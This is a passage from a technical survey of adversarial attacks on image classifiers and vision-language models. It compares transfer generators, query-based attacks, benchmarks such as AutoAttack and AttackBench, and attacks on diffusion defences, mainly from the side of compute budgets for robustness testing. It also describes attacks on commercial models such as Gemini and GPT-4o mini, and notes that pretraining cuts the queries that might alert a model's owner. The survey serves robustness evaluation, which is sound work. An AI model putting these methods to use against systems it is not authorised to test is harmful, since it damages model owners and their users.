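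The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost. In the last column, both the surrogates and the targets were trained on ImageNet with all 1,000 labels. Every group of surrogates included a MobileNet-V3 and a DenseNet-121.

| Other surrogates in the group | Two classes | 14 classes | About 25 classes | Shared data and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
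| VGG-11 and VGG-16 | – | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | – | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

A single surrogate with two classes lowered accuracy by only 20.5 points, while the best result with shared data was 71.9 points. The difference greatly exaggerates the value of knowing the target's data, because the number of surrogates also changed. With the number of surrogates fixed, going from about 25 classes to shared data and labels added between 4 and 14 points. Earlier studies probably overstated what an uninformed attacker can do, but attacks still worked without shared data and labels.

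Even this difference has more than one possible cause, because the surrogates in the last column were trained on different photographs, a much larger dataset and 40 times as many classes. To isolate the effect of the photographs, an experiment would train surrogates on an equally large scraped collection with all 1,000 labels.

The setting was also less strict than its name suggests, because the attacker had different photographs from the target's owner but of the same subjects. The generators trained on only six of the classes, including gorillas, koalas and tanks, and all six are also ImageNet classes. If each class supplied its full training set, the generators trained on about 6,000 images, a tiny part of the two million collected.

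Jalwana and colleagues tested only generators, so their results do not show whether the same restrictions weaken non-learned attacks more or less than learned ones. The BIA experiments suggest that they can weaken non-learned attacks more, since DIM, a non-learned attack, matched BIA when all the data came from ImageNet but fell far behind it on specialist classifiers. The targeted attacks that Liu and colleagues compared mostly shared ImageNet data with their targets, so S4ST's lead over trained generators may not hold for a target trained on unfamiliar data.

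### What labels add

CDA and BIA need no labels for the generator's training images, but the surrogate's training images still need them. Jalwana and colleagues took those labels from the image search terms, and people then checked the images.

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether true labels also help the generator. Their PDCL-Attack adds a loss based on CLIP, a pair of networks that represent images and text as comparable lists of numbers. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. The loss moves an altered image away from the text for its true label and towards the text for an unrelated label.

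The researchers trained several generators on ImageNet, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, and tested them on the specialist classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. LTP and GAMA are two other generator attacks, and GAMA also uses CLIP.

| Generator | Uses CLIP | Uses true labels for the CLIP loss | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | No | No | 79.3 |
| CDA | No | No | 69.9 |
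| BIA | No | No | 51.1 |
| LTP | No | No | 49.9 |
| GAMA | Yes | No | 48.6 |
| PDCL-Attack, fixed text | Yes | Yes | 46.7 |
| PDCL-Attack, learned text | Yes | Yes | 43.9 |

Adding true labels with a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a koala" lowered accuracy by about two points compared with GAMA, though some of that may come from other changes to the loss. Replacing the phrase with 16 word vectors trained on 16 labelled images per class lowered accuracy by almost three more points. Training took about 33 hours, compared with 12 for BIA.

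The choice of loss made a much larger difference. All these generators trained on the same ImageNet photographs, yet accuracy after the attack ranged from 79.3% to 43.9%. Switching from CDA to BIA alone lowered it by 19 points without any labels. A tester with a limited budget would probably gain more from a better loss than from labelling images.

Targeted attacks can require a different kind of labelling. TTP, for example, trains on photographs of the target class, which someone has to find and sort.

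### How many images are enough

Because the loss matters so much, comparing generators from different studies gives only weak evidence of how many images they need. Experiments that change the amount of data but keep the method the same give better evidence. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations worked much better when computed from 10,000 images than from 500, though their method used no generator.

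In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) reached higher fooling rates with the same number of images. They trained a generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, to produce a universal pattern. The loss combined cross-entropy with a term that strongly activates the surrogate classifier's first layer, because different classifiers resemble each other most there. At a bound of 10/255, the patterns fooled the classifier they were trained against on 93.4% of images, averaged over three classifiers.

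Hashemi and colleagues also compared their method with two attacks that need no photographs. Fast Feature Fool, which relies only on the surrogate's activations, reached 40.2%. The second attack reconstructs typical images of each class from the surrogate and trains a generator on them. It reached 68.4%, compared with 80.0% for the patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which are computed from real images. When the patterns were computed on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, these two methods performed about equally well (47.2% and 47.0%). A classifier's parameters can therefore replace some of the missing data.

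Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a BIA generator on a much smaller dataset, 5,794 photographs of birds, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. This generator lowered the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers to 44.2%, whereas generators trained on ImageNet usually lowered it to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy at 82.6%, compared with between 57% and 72% for the ImageNet generators. The researchers conclude that a large dataset is necessary.

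The experiment changed more than the number of images. The bird images were less varied than ImageNet's, and the surrogate had learned a narrower task. If the bird generator trained for one epoch in batches of 16, as the others did, it received about 360 updates instead of 75,000. CDA's good results with 50,000 comics suggest that an attack can work with far fewer than 1.2 million images if its surrogate suits the target.

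Measuring how many images a generator needs would require training generators on random subsets of one dataset, say 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, with the same surrogate, loss and number of updates. None of the comparisons here does this. The published totals were large enough to work, but fewer images might have been enough.

### Vision-language models and 400 million images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input, for instance to describe a photograph or answer questions about it. An attacker may want to alter a photograph so that the model describes a chosen target image instead. The number of possible target images is unlimited, so training a generator for each one is impractical.

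Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained one generator that accepts any target image. CLIP's image encoder E turns the target x into a list of 512 numbers, and a trained decoder F turns those numbers into a perturbation. The attack adds this to an unrelated photograph r, and training aims for

E(r + F(E(x))) ≈ E(x)

so that the encoder represents the altered photograph as if it were the target. The loss also makes the result differ from other images in the batch. The target image supplies the goal of the training, so no labels are necessary.

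Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the decoder on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web, for 520,000 steps on three A100 processors. Each step used 1,800 images, so the training required at least 936 million gradients through the encoder. A 300-step gradient attack would compute the same number of gradients if it were run on 3.1 million images. They then trained the decoder for another 20 epochs on a smaller dataset suited to the task. For the strongest versions, they added two more surrogates at this stage.

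The table compares AnyAttack with three attacks that search for a separate perturbation for each image, all with perturbations bounded by 16/255. SU is the self-universality attack, and SASD-WS first retrains its surrogate model. The retrieval score measures how often CLIP matches the altered image with descriptions of the target, and the classification score measures how often a model classifies such a description as correct. For the commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, an attack succeeded if the model rated the target's description as at least partly relevant to the altered image.

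| Attack | Training for the attack | Retrieval score (%) | Classification score (%) | Gemini (%) | GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | None | 1.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 2 |
| SU | None | 20.9 | 13.7 | 0 | 11 |
| SASD-WS | Surrogate only | 19.3 | 24.3 | 5 | 28 |
| AnyAttack, one encoder | Generator | 22.6 | 17.5 | – | – |
| AnyAttack, two more surrogates | Generator | 25.8 | 44.8 | 31 | 38 |

The full version of AnyAttack did best on every measure, with a large lead on Gemini. On GPT, it succeeded on ten more of the 100 images than SASD-WS did, a small difference for a sample of that size. Both commercial models date from 2024, so these rates do not apply to current models.

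AnyAttack's lead may come more from its extra surrogates than from its pretraining. With only one encoder, AnyAttack was less than two points ahead of SU on retrieval and behind SASD-WS on classification. Adding two surrogates raised its classification score from 17.5% to 44.8%. SU was not given the same surrogates, although extra surrogates can also make a non-learned attack much stronger, as they did for the logit attack.

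Pretraining helped the decoder itself, which did much worse when Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained it from scratch on the smaller dataset. However, the pretrained decoder had received far more updates, so the result does not show that it needed 400 million different images.

M-Attack (2025) trains nothing for the attack. It repeatedly crops the image at random and uses public encoders to make the crops resemble the target. The attacker needs only the image and its target, though the encoders themselves were trained on large datasets. Random cropping plays a similar role to random rescaling in S4ST. SU and AttackVLM are weak evidence of what an untrained attack can do, so a fair test of AnyAttack's pretraining would compare AnyAttack with M-Attack using the same encoders.

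Zhang, Ye and colleagues generated 1,000 images on one A100 in batches of 250 and found that AnyAttack, once trained, took less time and memory than the competing attacks. These measurements exclude pretraining, which later users do not have to repeat. *VisInject* (2026) used the public weights without retraining, so each new photograph needed only a pass through the encoder and decoder. For such a user, AnyAttack has the same advantage as a borrowed network. AnyAttack can imitate a chosen picture but cannot make a model produce a chosen phrase, and more training images would not change that.

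### Training that saves queries

Attackers may also train in advance to send fewer queries to the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that large numbers of queries are expensive and likely to alert the model's owner. Training can therefore be worthwhile even if it uses more computation than it saves, as long as it avoids large numbers of queries.

Square Attack requires no training. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes how it works when the target returns a score for each label. The attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour value by the maximum amount allowed. It then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square and queries the target, keeping the change only if it reduces the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. It stops when the target gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

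Square Attack uses no gradients, surrogate model or training images. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it succeeded about as often as projected gradient descent, which had white-box access. On ImageNet classifiers, it failed less often and needed far fewer queries than several earlier query-based attacks.

TREMBA (2019) and Simulator Attack (2021) train in advance to reduce the number of queries to the target. TREMBA trains a generator on a surrogate model so that a short list of numbers controls the perturbation, then uses queries to adjust only those numbers. Simulator Attack trains a network on records of earlier query attacks, then uses it to predict some of the target's outputs instead of querying for them. The same training may work for many later images, but how much it helps depends on how closely the target resembles the models used in training.

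The number of queries saved is meaningful only if the attacks have the same bound, goal and success rate. Mahmood and Rathbun also separate attacks that use the target's scores from those that use only its label, since scores reveal much more per query. If training takes ten hours and saves 200 queries per image at the same success rate, it saves 200,000 queries over 1,000 images, or one query for every 0.18 seconds of training. A tester who runs the target locally might do better to make the extra queries, but an attacker who pays for each query or faces a daily limit would probably prefer to train.

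Jalwana and colleagues used the target to label extra images for training two-class surrogates, which then imitated it more closely. Adding 100,000 images per class, each a simple blend of two photographs, improved the attack by about 3.5%. They then trained a hardened ResNet-18 on their scraped images and used it to move photographs gradually towards another class to find the point where the target's label changed. Adding only 10,000 of these images per class improved the attack by 5.1%. Training the ResNet-18 required labelled photographs and a lot of computation for the hardening, but no queries to the target.

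## Benchmarks with a fixed budget, and the choice of attacks for robustness tests

A tester with limited computation has to decide which attacks to run and how long to run each one. Some benchmarks test many attacks on the same images and models with the same number of passes, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies.

### Why adding attacks can only lower robust accuracy

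An image counts as robust only if every attack in the test fails on it. For a set of attacks A and N images, robust accuracy is

R(A) = (1/N) Σᵢ min over a in A of [f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the classifier f still gives the true label yᵢ after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse, so it can't raise R(A). The share of images that f would classify correctly under every possible change within the bound is at most R(A).

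A fast but weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. Suppose a fast attack leaves an accuracy of 60% and a slow one leaves 45%. A test with both attacks gives at most 45%. Averaging the two would give 52.5%, a looser upper bound, and adding more weak attacks to the average would loosen it further.

The rule holds only if the altered images stay within the bound and keep their true labels, and if the model always gives the same answer to the same image. A randomised defence can fail by chance, so a tester who keeps trying will eventually count almost any image as broken.

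### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with a step size that adapts during the search and cross-entropy as the loss.
- APGD-T runs the same search towards several wrong labels in turn. Its loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not weaken the gradient.
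- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack is a random search without gradients, so it can succeed on a model whose gradients are misleading.

In AutoAttack's standard settings, APGD-CE takes 100 steps, APGD-T and FAB each take 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries. If a gradient step takes as much computation as two forward passes, an image that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks requires the equivalent of roughly 8,800 forward passes. An image that is misclassified early requires far fewer, because AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

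RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers, uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. The benchmark allows pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected 71 models from the ranking. The CIFAR-10 models averaged 86.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.7% robust accuracy. The ImageNet models averaged 60.7% and 30.8%.

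For a typical CIFAR-10 model from this group, AutoAttack takes about 50 million forward passes on just the 5,670 of 10,000 test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent on every image the model originally classifies correctly take about 350,000. AutoAttack needs over 140 times as much computation, but its fixed settings make results comparable across models. Gavrikov and Keuper note that some researchers consider the perturbation bounds too large because perturbations of that size are easy to detect.

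### AttackBench: 102 implementations with the same number of passes

RobustBench compares models under one set of attacks, while *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares the attacks themselves. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the better ones on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could use a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

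The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack has used its budget, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the search cannot make further progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial image found, because some implementations return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

#### The optimality score

Some attacks maximise the loss within a fixed bound, and others look for the smallest change that works. To compare both kinds, Cinà and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A strong attack brings accuracy down quickly, so the area under its curve is small. They also built a curve for the best result on each image from any attack in the benchmark. An attack's score on one model is

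optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best results)

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the size at which the best results bring accuracy to zero. For example, let ρ be 0.9 and ε₀ be 10, in units of 1/255. If the two areas are 4 and 3, the score is (9 − 4) / (9 − 3), or 83%. The final score is the average over the models.

An attack with a fixed bound has to run several times to find the smallest bound at which it succeeds. The benchmark allows ten runs that share the 2,000 passes, so each run has about 200 passes, enough for about 100 gradient steps.

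The table gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. BIM is projected gradient descent without a random start, and PDPGD minimizes the change. Foolbox, AdvLib and ART are software libraries.

| Attack | Source of the code | Optimality (%) | Forward / backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Original or AdvLib | 97.5 | 775 / 755 | 712 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6 | 999 / 989 | 692 |
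| PDPGD | AdvLib | 90.8 | 992 / 992 | 285 |
| APGD | ART | 77.5 | 1,037 / 504 | 390 |
| One gradient step | Several libraries | 62.9 | 40 / 20 | 8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | ART or AdvLib | 62.5 | 1,321 / 640 | 2,314 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8 | 129 / 128 | 64 |

The one-step attack scored as high as the Carlini and Wagner attack in about 1/300 of the time. Among the top attacks, APGD-T scored 97.6%, nearly the same as APGD, and took 626 seconds. No attack reached 100%, so even the best attack missed some smaller changes that another attack found. This supports combining attacks, as AutoAttack does.

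#### Equal passes, unequal times

The times in the table are evidently for one batch of 128 images on the slowest of the five models. A thousand gradient steps on all 10,000 test images would take hours.

BIM from Foolbox and projected gradient descent from AdvLib used almost the same number of passes, but BIM took 692 seconds and projected gradient descent took 282. With one image at a time, both attacks took about ten seconds, so the difference comes from batching. During the search for the smallest bound, each image in a batch soon needs its own bound, and only AdvLib supports this for attacks with a fixed bound. A fixed budget of passes allows a fair comparison of the attacks' strength, but a tester who is short of time also needs timings at the batch size they plan to use.

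#### Different versions of the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can also differ greatly in strength. When the benchmark limited the sum of all pixel changes, the original APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the ART version scored about 26%. The ART version starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller bounds.

On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the AdvLib version of APGD scored 97.0% and the original scored 39.1%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used a loss based on the ratio of logit differences. Some versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack and FAB compute two gradients when one is enough. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

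Most of the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step size, and they take smaller steps towards the end. Both features require almost no computation, so it is worth checking the loss, the step sizes and the number of starts before adding more steps.

AttackBench contains no learned attacks, and its budget would not suit them because it counts only passes through the model under attack. A trained generator would appear to need no passes, and passes through a surrogate network would not count. A benchmark for both learned and non-learned attacks would have to measure operations or seconds, including those spent on training.

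### TA-Bench: generators against a well-tuned gradient attack

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) includes learned attacks in its benchmark, TA-Bench. It compares five generators with a non-learned attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten target models classified correctly. All six attacks used the same ResNet-152 surrogate and a bound of 8/255.

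At each step, the non-learned attack adds random noise to the image, drops half the patches of the perturbation at random, and resizes and shifts the result. It then takes a gradient step with momentum. Because it makes only one altered copy of the image per step, it needs no more gradient computations than an ordinary iterative attack.

The table gives the accuracy that each attack left. GAPF appears to be the generator that Yang, Jeong and Yoon call LTP.

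| Attack | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT-B (%) | Swin-B (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 52.5 | 43.7 | 70.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 80.2 |
| TTP | 44.0 | 32.1 | 59.1 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 77.9 |
| CDA | 35.2 | 31.5 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 70.0 |
| BIA | 31.3 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 68.2 |
| GAPF | 7.2 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 52.9 |
| Non-learned combination | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 31.1 |

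GAPF was slightly better on VGG-19, but the non-learned attack did best on average by over 20 points. Its lead was largest on the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B, which differ most from the surrogate.

#### Whether the comparison was fair

The benchmark did not give the attacks equal amounts of computation. The non-learned attack ran for 100 steps on each image, which took 500,000 gradients for the whole test. Training a generator for one epoch on ImageNet takes about 1.2 million gradients, but the generator then needs only one forward pass for each new image. The non-learned attack therefore used less computation on this test set, but a generator would use less on a much larger one. Li, Guo and colleagues do not report how long the attacks took.

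Three features of the test may have put the generators at a disadvantage:

- The researchers downloaded trained generators instead of training new ones for this bound. The original experiments used 10/255 for CDA and BIA and 16/255 for TTP, and a generator made for large changes can lose much of its strength when the changes have to be smaller.
- TTP and C-GSP try to force a chosen label, but the benchmark counts only whether the model loses the true one.
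- The non-learned attack was the best of many combinations that the researchers had tried on the same set of models. This probably mattered little, since the top three combinations were within 0.05 points of each other.

A new generator trained for 8/255 could therefore do better, but the result still weakens the case that attacks need a generator to transfer to unfamiliar models.

How strong the generators look in the benchmark also depends on which gradient attack they are compared with. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the plain iterative attack left an average accuracy of 87.8%, while the combination left 35.7% with the same number of gradients. All five generators would look strong if they were compared only with the plain attack.

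Li, Guo and colleagues ran a similar check on three non-learned attacks that average many gradients per step, including the variance tuning used in VMI-FGSM. Simple attacks that change the image randomly and use the same number of gradients did slightly better. The benefit that earlier papers attributed to these attacks may have come mostly from the extra gradients.

### Getting more from a limited budget

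Spiking-PGD, the attack by Hou and colleagues that reuses earlier results for layers that have barely changed, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. At each step, it recomputes a layer only if

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ ≥ ρ

where aₜ is the layer's input at step t and ρ is a threshold that the tester chooses.

Stopping an attack early stops it for all layers at once, although some layers' activations stabilize sooner than others. In an unhardened ResNet-18, the activations of the second-to-last layer changed by 47% in the first recorded step and by 12% in the fourth, while those of the first layer changed by about 1% in every step.

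When a layer reuses a stored output, that output does not depend on the current input, so the software would compute a gradient of zero in the backward pass and the image would get no useful update. Spiking-PGD therefore passes the gradient through the layer as if the layer had just computed the output. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker at low budgets.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than three ordinary iterative attacks at equal computation. The advantage was largest when the compute budget was small. Spiking-PGD also saved more computation at smaller perturbation bounds, where the activations change less.

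Hou and colleagues report these savings as the share of full layer computations, relative to 20 ordinary steps, not as measured time. The correction still needs a backward computation for each reused layer. If those computations run in full and the published share leaves them out, reducing the forward work to 30% would reduce the total only to about 65%. Checking the threshold and storing old outputs also take time and memory.

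### When the defence contains a diffusion model

Some defences run a diffusion model on every image before classifying it. The defence adds noise and then removes it, which should also remove an attacker's perturbation. A white-box attack on such a defence is still non-learned by the definition used here, because the diffusion model is part of the target. But the attack has to backpropagate through the whole denoising chain, which can take more memory than the processor has.

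Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed this limit by recomputing intermediate results, as some diffusion attacks do. Their method stores only the image and the random noise for each step. The gradient is exact, and GPU memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

In a test on a processor with 16 GB, ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory on chains longer than 150 steps. MEFA handled 1,500 steps, but took about twice as long on chains short enough for both methods.

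#### How the gradient affects the result

The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion defence under attacks with a perturbation bound of 8/255. Before the attacks, accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.7%, except with the shortened chain, where it was 87.1%. Du and colleagues tested the adjoint method on 100 images and the other methods on 510.

| How the attack gets its gradient | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Minutes per image |
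|---|---|---|
| Skips the defence in the backward pass (BPDA) | 86.1 | – |
| Approximates it with the adjoint method | 91.7 | 23 |
| Approximates it with a different loss (DiffAttack) | 61.6 | – |
| Uses fewer denoising steps | 50.6 | 4 |
| Computes it exactly (MEFA) | 41.8 | 18 |

A tester who could not compute the exact gradient might have reported a robust accuracy more than twice as high. The adjoint method was slower than MEFA and barely lowered accuracy, so a long running time does not mean an attack is strong. The shortened chain may be a good first test, because it caused most of the drop in accuracy in less than a quarter of the time.

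Du and colleagues also attacked an energy-based defence, which moves the image through 1,500 small random steps towards more typical images. They trained a new version of the defence with smoother activation functions, and its accuracy was 49.8% when the attack skipped the defence in the backward pass and 6.1% with exact gradients. Exact gradients give no advantage against the original version, because the second derivatives they need are zero almost everywhere. The original version still classified 53.5% of images correctly under attack, but it is unclear how much of that is real robustness.

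#### The cost of random defences

The diffusion defence uses new random noise each time it runs, so MEFA averages the gradient over 20 runs at each of its 100 attack steps. Each run has 100 denoising steps, which makes 200,000 denoising steps per image. Each denoising step needs a forward pass, a second forward pass to recompute the results, and a backward pass. One experiment took nine days on RTX A2000 processors.

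The tester also has to decide when an image counts as misclassified. Du and colleagues saved the altered images, ran the defence on each one 50 more times and averaged the classifier's outputs. In three repeated tests on 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one run per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% when averaging 50 runs. For the energy-based defence, the 50 extra runs took 27 seconds per image, while repeating the whole attack took 13 minutes.

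The original DiffAttack study reported an accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 61.6% in this check, though not necessarily on the same images. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first random failure makes an attack look stronger than it is. Published robust accuracy for random defences can therefore be too low as well as too high.

Long attacks also limit how many images can be tested. With 510 images, a robust accuracy of 42% has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues could test only 100 images, so their result of 22% has a margin of about eight points.

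### Choosing attacks for a test

#### Which attacks to run first

Before measuring robustness, a tester can run an attack on a few images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A working attack should succeed on all of them, so Cinà and colleagues treat failures as a sign that the attack is faulty. This check takes minutes and can prevent days of useless computation.

With white-box access, the best first attack is usually projected gradient descent or APGD with 20 to 100 steps. Neither needs training data, and both work on every new version of the model. Once the model misclassifies an attacked image, that image needs no further attacks, so the tester can run slower attacks only on the images the model still classifies correctly.

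The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, for example, classified 87.3% of images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step gradient attack. Suppose the tester also wants to run a strong attack that takes as much computation per image as 4,000 forward passes. Running it on all 8,730 correctly classified images in a test set of 10,000 takes the equivalent of about 35 million passes. Running the 20-step attack first, and the strong attack only on the images still classified correctly, reduces the total to about 19 million, with the same or lower robust accuracy.

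Images that survive the earlier attacks should then be tested with attacks that fail for different reasons, such as one that uses a different loss and one that uses no gradients. If Square Attack, which is gradient-free, succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading, and more gradient steps will not help much.

Transfer attacks are a poor substitute for white-box access. In TA-Bench, the non-learned combination was strong against ordinary classifiers but left three hardened ones with an average accuracy of 94.7%. A tester who can see only the target's outputs may have no better option. In that case, it is worth spending some of the budget on choosing a surrogate. Transformers were often better surrogates than older networks, and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogate lowered average accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 35.7% for the standard version.

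#### Screening with a generator or a fixed set

Screening means running a fast test for obvious weaknesses before a thorough one. A generator suits screening when the target stays the same, its gradients are slow to compute, and there are thousands of images to attack. Tricker's break-even point ranges from about 600 to 8,000 images, depending on the detector and the competing attack. Someone who already has a suitable generator can use it on much smaller sets.

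Testing with ready-made adversarial images takes even less computation. RAID contains 72,000 such images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. The tester only has to run the detector on them, without computing gradients or training anything, and can compare several detectors on the same inputs. But the images were made to attack other detectors, so this is a transfer test. A developer can also improve the score by training on the published images without making the detector more robust to new attacks.

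If a detector fails a screening test, it has a real weakness, and the tester may not need to go further. If it passes, the result is only a loose upper bound on its robustness, and the tester should then run a white-box attack.

#### Why a generator goes stale

Retraining the model turns an existing generator into a transfer attack, as in the worked example with five model versions, so its success rate may fall even if the new version is no more robust.

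A tester can check whether a generator is out of date by running a short gradient attack on a few hundred images against both the old and new versions of the model. If the generator's success rate falls on the new version but the gradient attack's does not, the tester should retrain or drop the generator.

The problem is greatest in adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on attacked images, because the model's parameters change after every batch. A generator trained beforehand would keep producing the same kind of perturbation, and the classifier could learn to resist that kind while remaining vulnerable to others. Similarly, the classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist their filter attack correctly classified only 5.5% of images attacked with I-FGSM.

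Hou and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten gradient steps per image takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Updating a generator alongside the classifier could take less. If G is the computation for one pass through the generator and M is the computation for one pass through the classifier, one generator update takes about 3G + 2M and ten gradient steps take 20M, so the update takes less if G is less than 6M. But a single update may not be enough for the generator to keep up with the classifier, and the final test should still use a new gradient attack.

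Starting with rougher attacks also saves computation. With Spiking-PGD, Hou and colleagues gradually lowered the threshold from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 but recovered as the attacks became more exact.

#### Changes outside pixel bounds

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under real attacks. Tests that set a small bound on pixel changes leave out changes of colour, texture and shape that a real attacker might use. For example, ColorFool's colour changes defeated a classifier hardened against pixel attacks.

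A pretrained network is worth the extra computation when it can make a relevant change to the image that a simpler attack cannot. To test changes in colour, a tester can start with ReColorAdv, which took as long as cAdv and needs no pretrained network. For textures and shapes, a diffusion attack may be the only practical choice. It can take a minute or more per image, so it makes sense to run it on a few hundred images and have people check that the original labels still apply.

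Results for colour and diffusion attacks should stay separate from those for pixel attacks. Combining them into one robust accuracy would make a model tested with colour and diffusion attacks look worse than an equally robust model tested only with pixel attacks.

### What a cost report should state

Most of the published timings leave out something a tester needs to apply them elsewhere. The table lists what to report and why.

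| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor, its memory, and which stages the time includes | ACA took longer on a newer processor than on an older one in another study, so naming the processor is not enough |
| Batch size | The size for each attack, with times for single images and full batches | Two attacks can be equally fast on single images but differ by more than a factor of two in batches |
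| Iterations | Steps, random starts, gradients per step, any early stopping, and the version of the code | Five starts instead of one made APGD much weaker within the same budget |
| Training time | Epochs, time per epoch, the number of networks, and runs that failed or served to choose settings | Training can take longer than all the attacks that follow |
| Data | Images and labels for the generator, the surrogate and any borrowed network | An attack without a generator may still depend on a surrogate trained on a million images |
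| Number of images | How many the attack altered, and how many for each label and model | A generator that saves time on 10,000 images may waste it on 1,000 |
| Success | Results on the same images and models, with the same bound, goal and access to the target | A faster attack may only be a weaker one |

A single time and success rate can mislead, because most attacks can run for more or fewer steps. A benchmark is more useful if it reports robust accuracy at several time limits, such as one second, ten seconds and one minute per image, along with the training time. Testers can then compare attacks at the budget they have.
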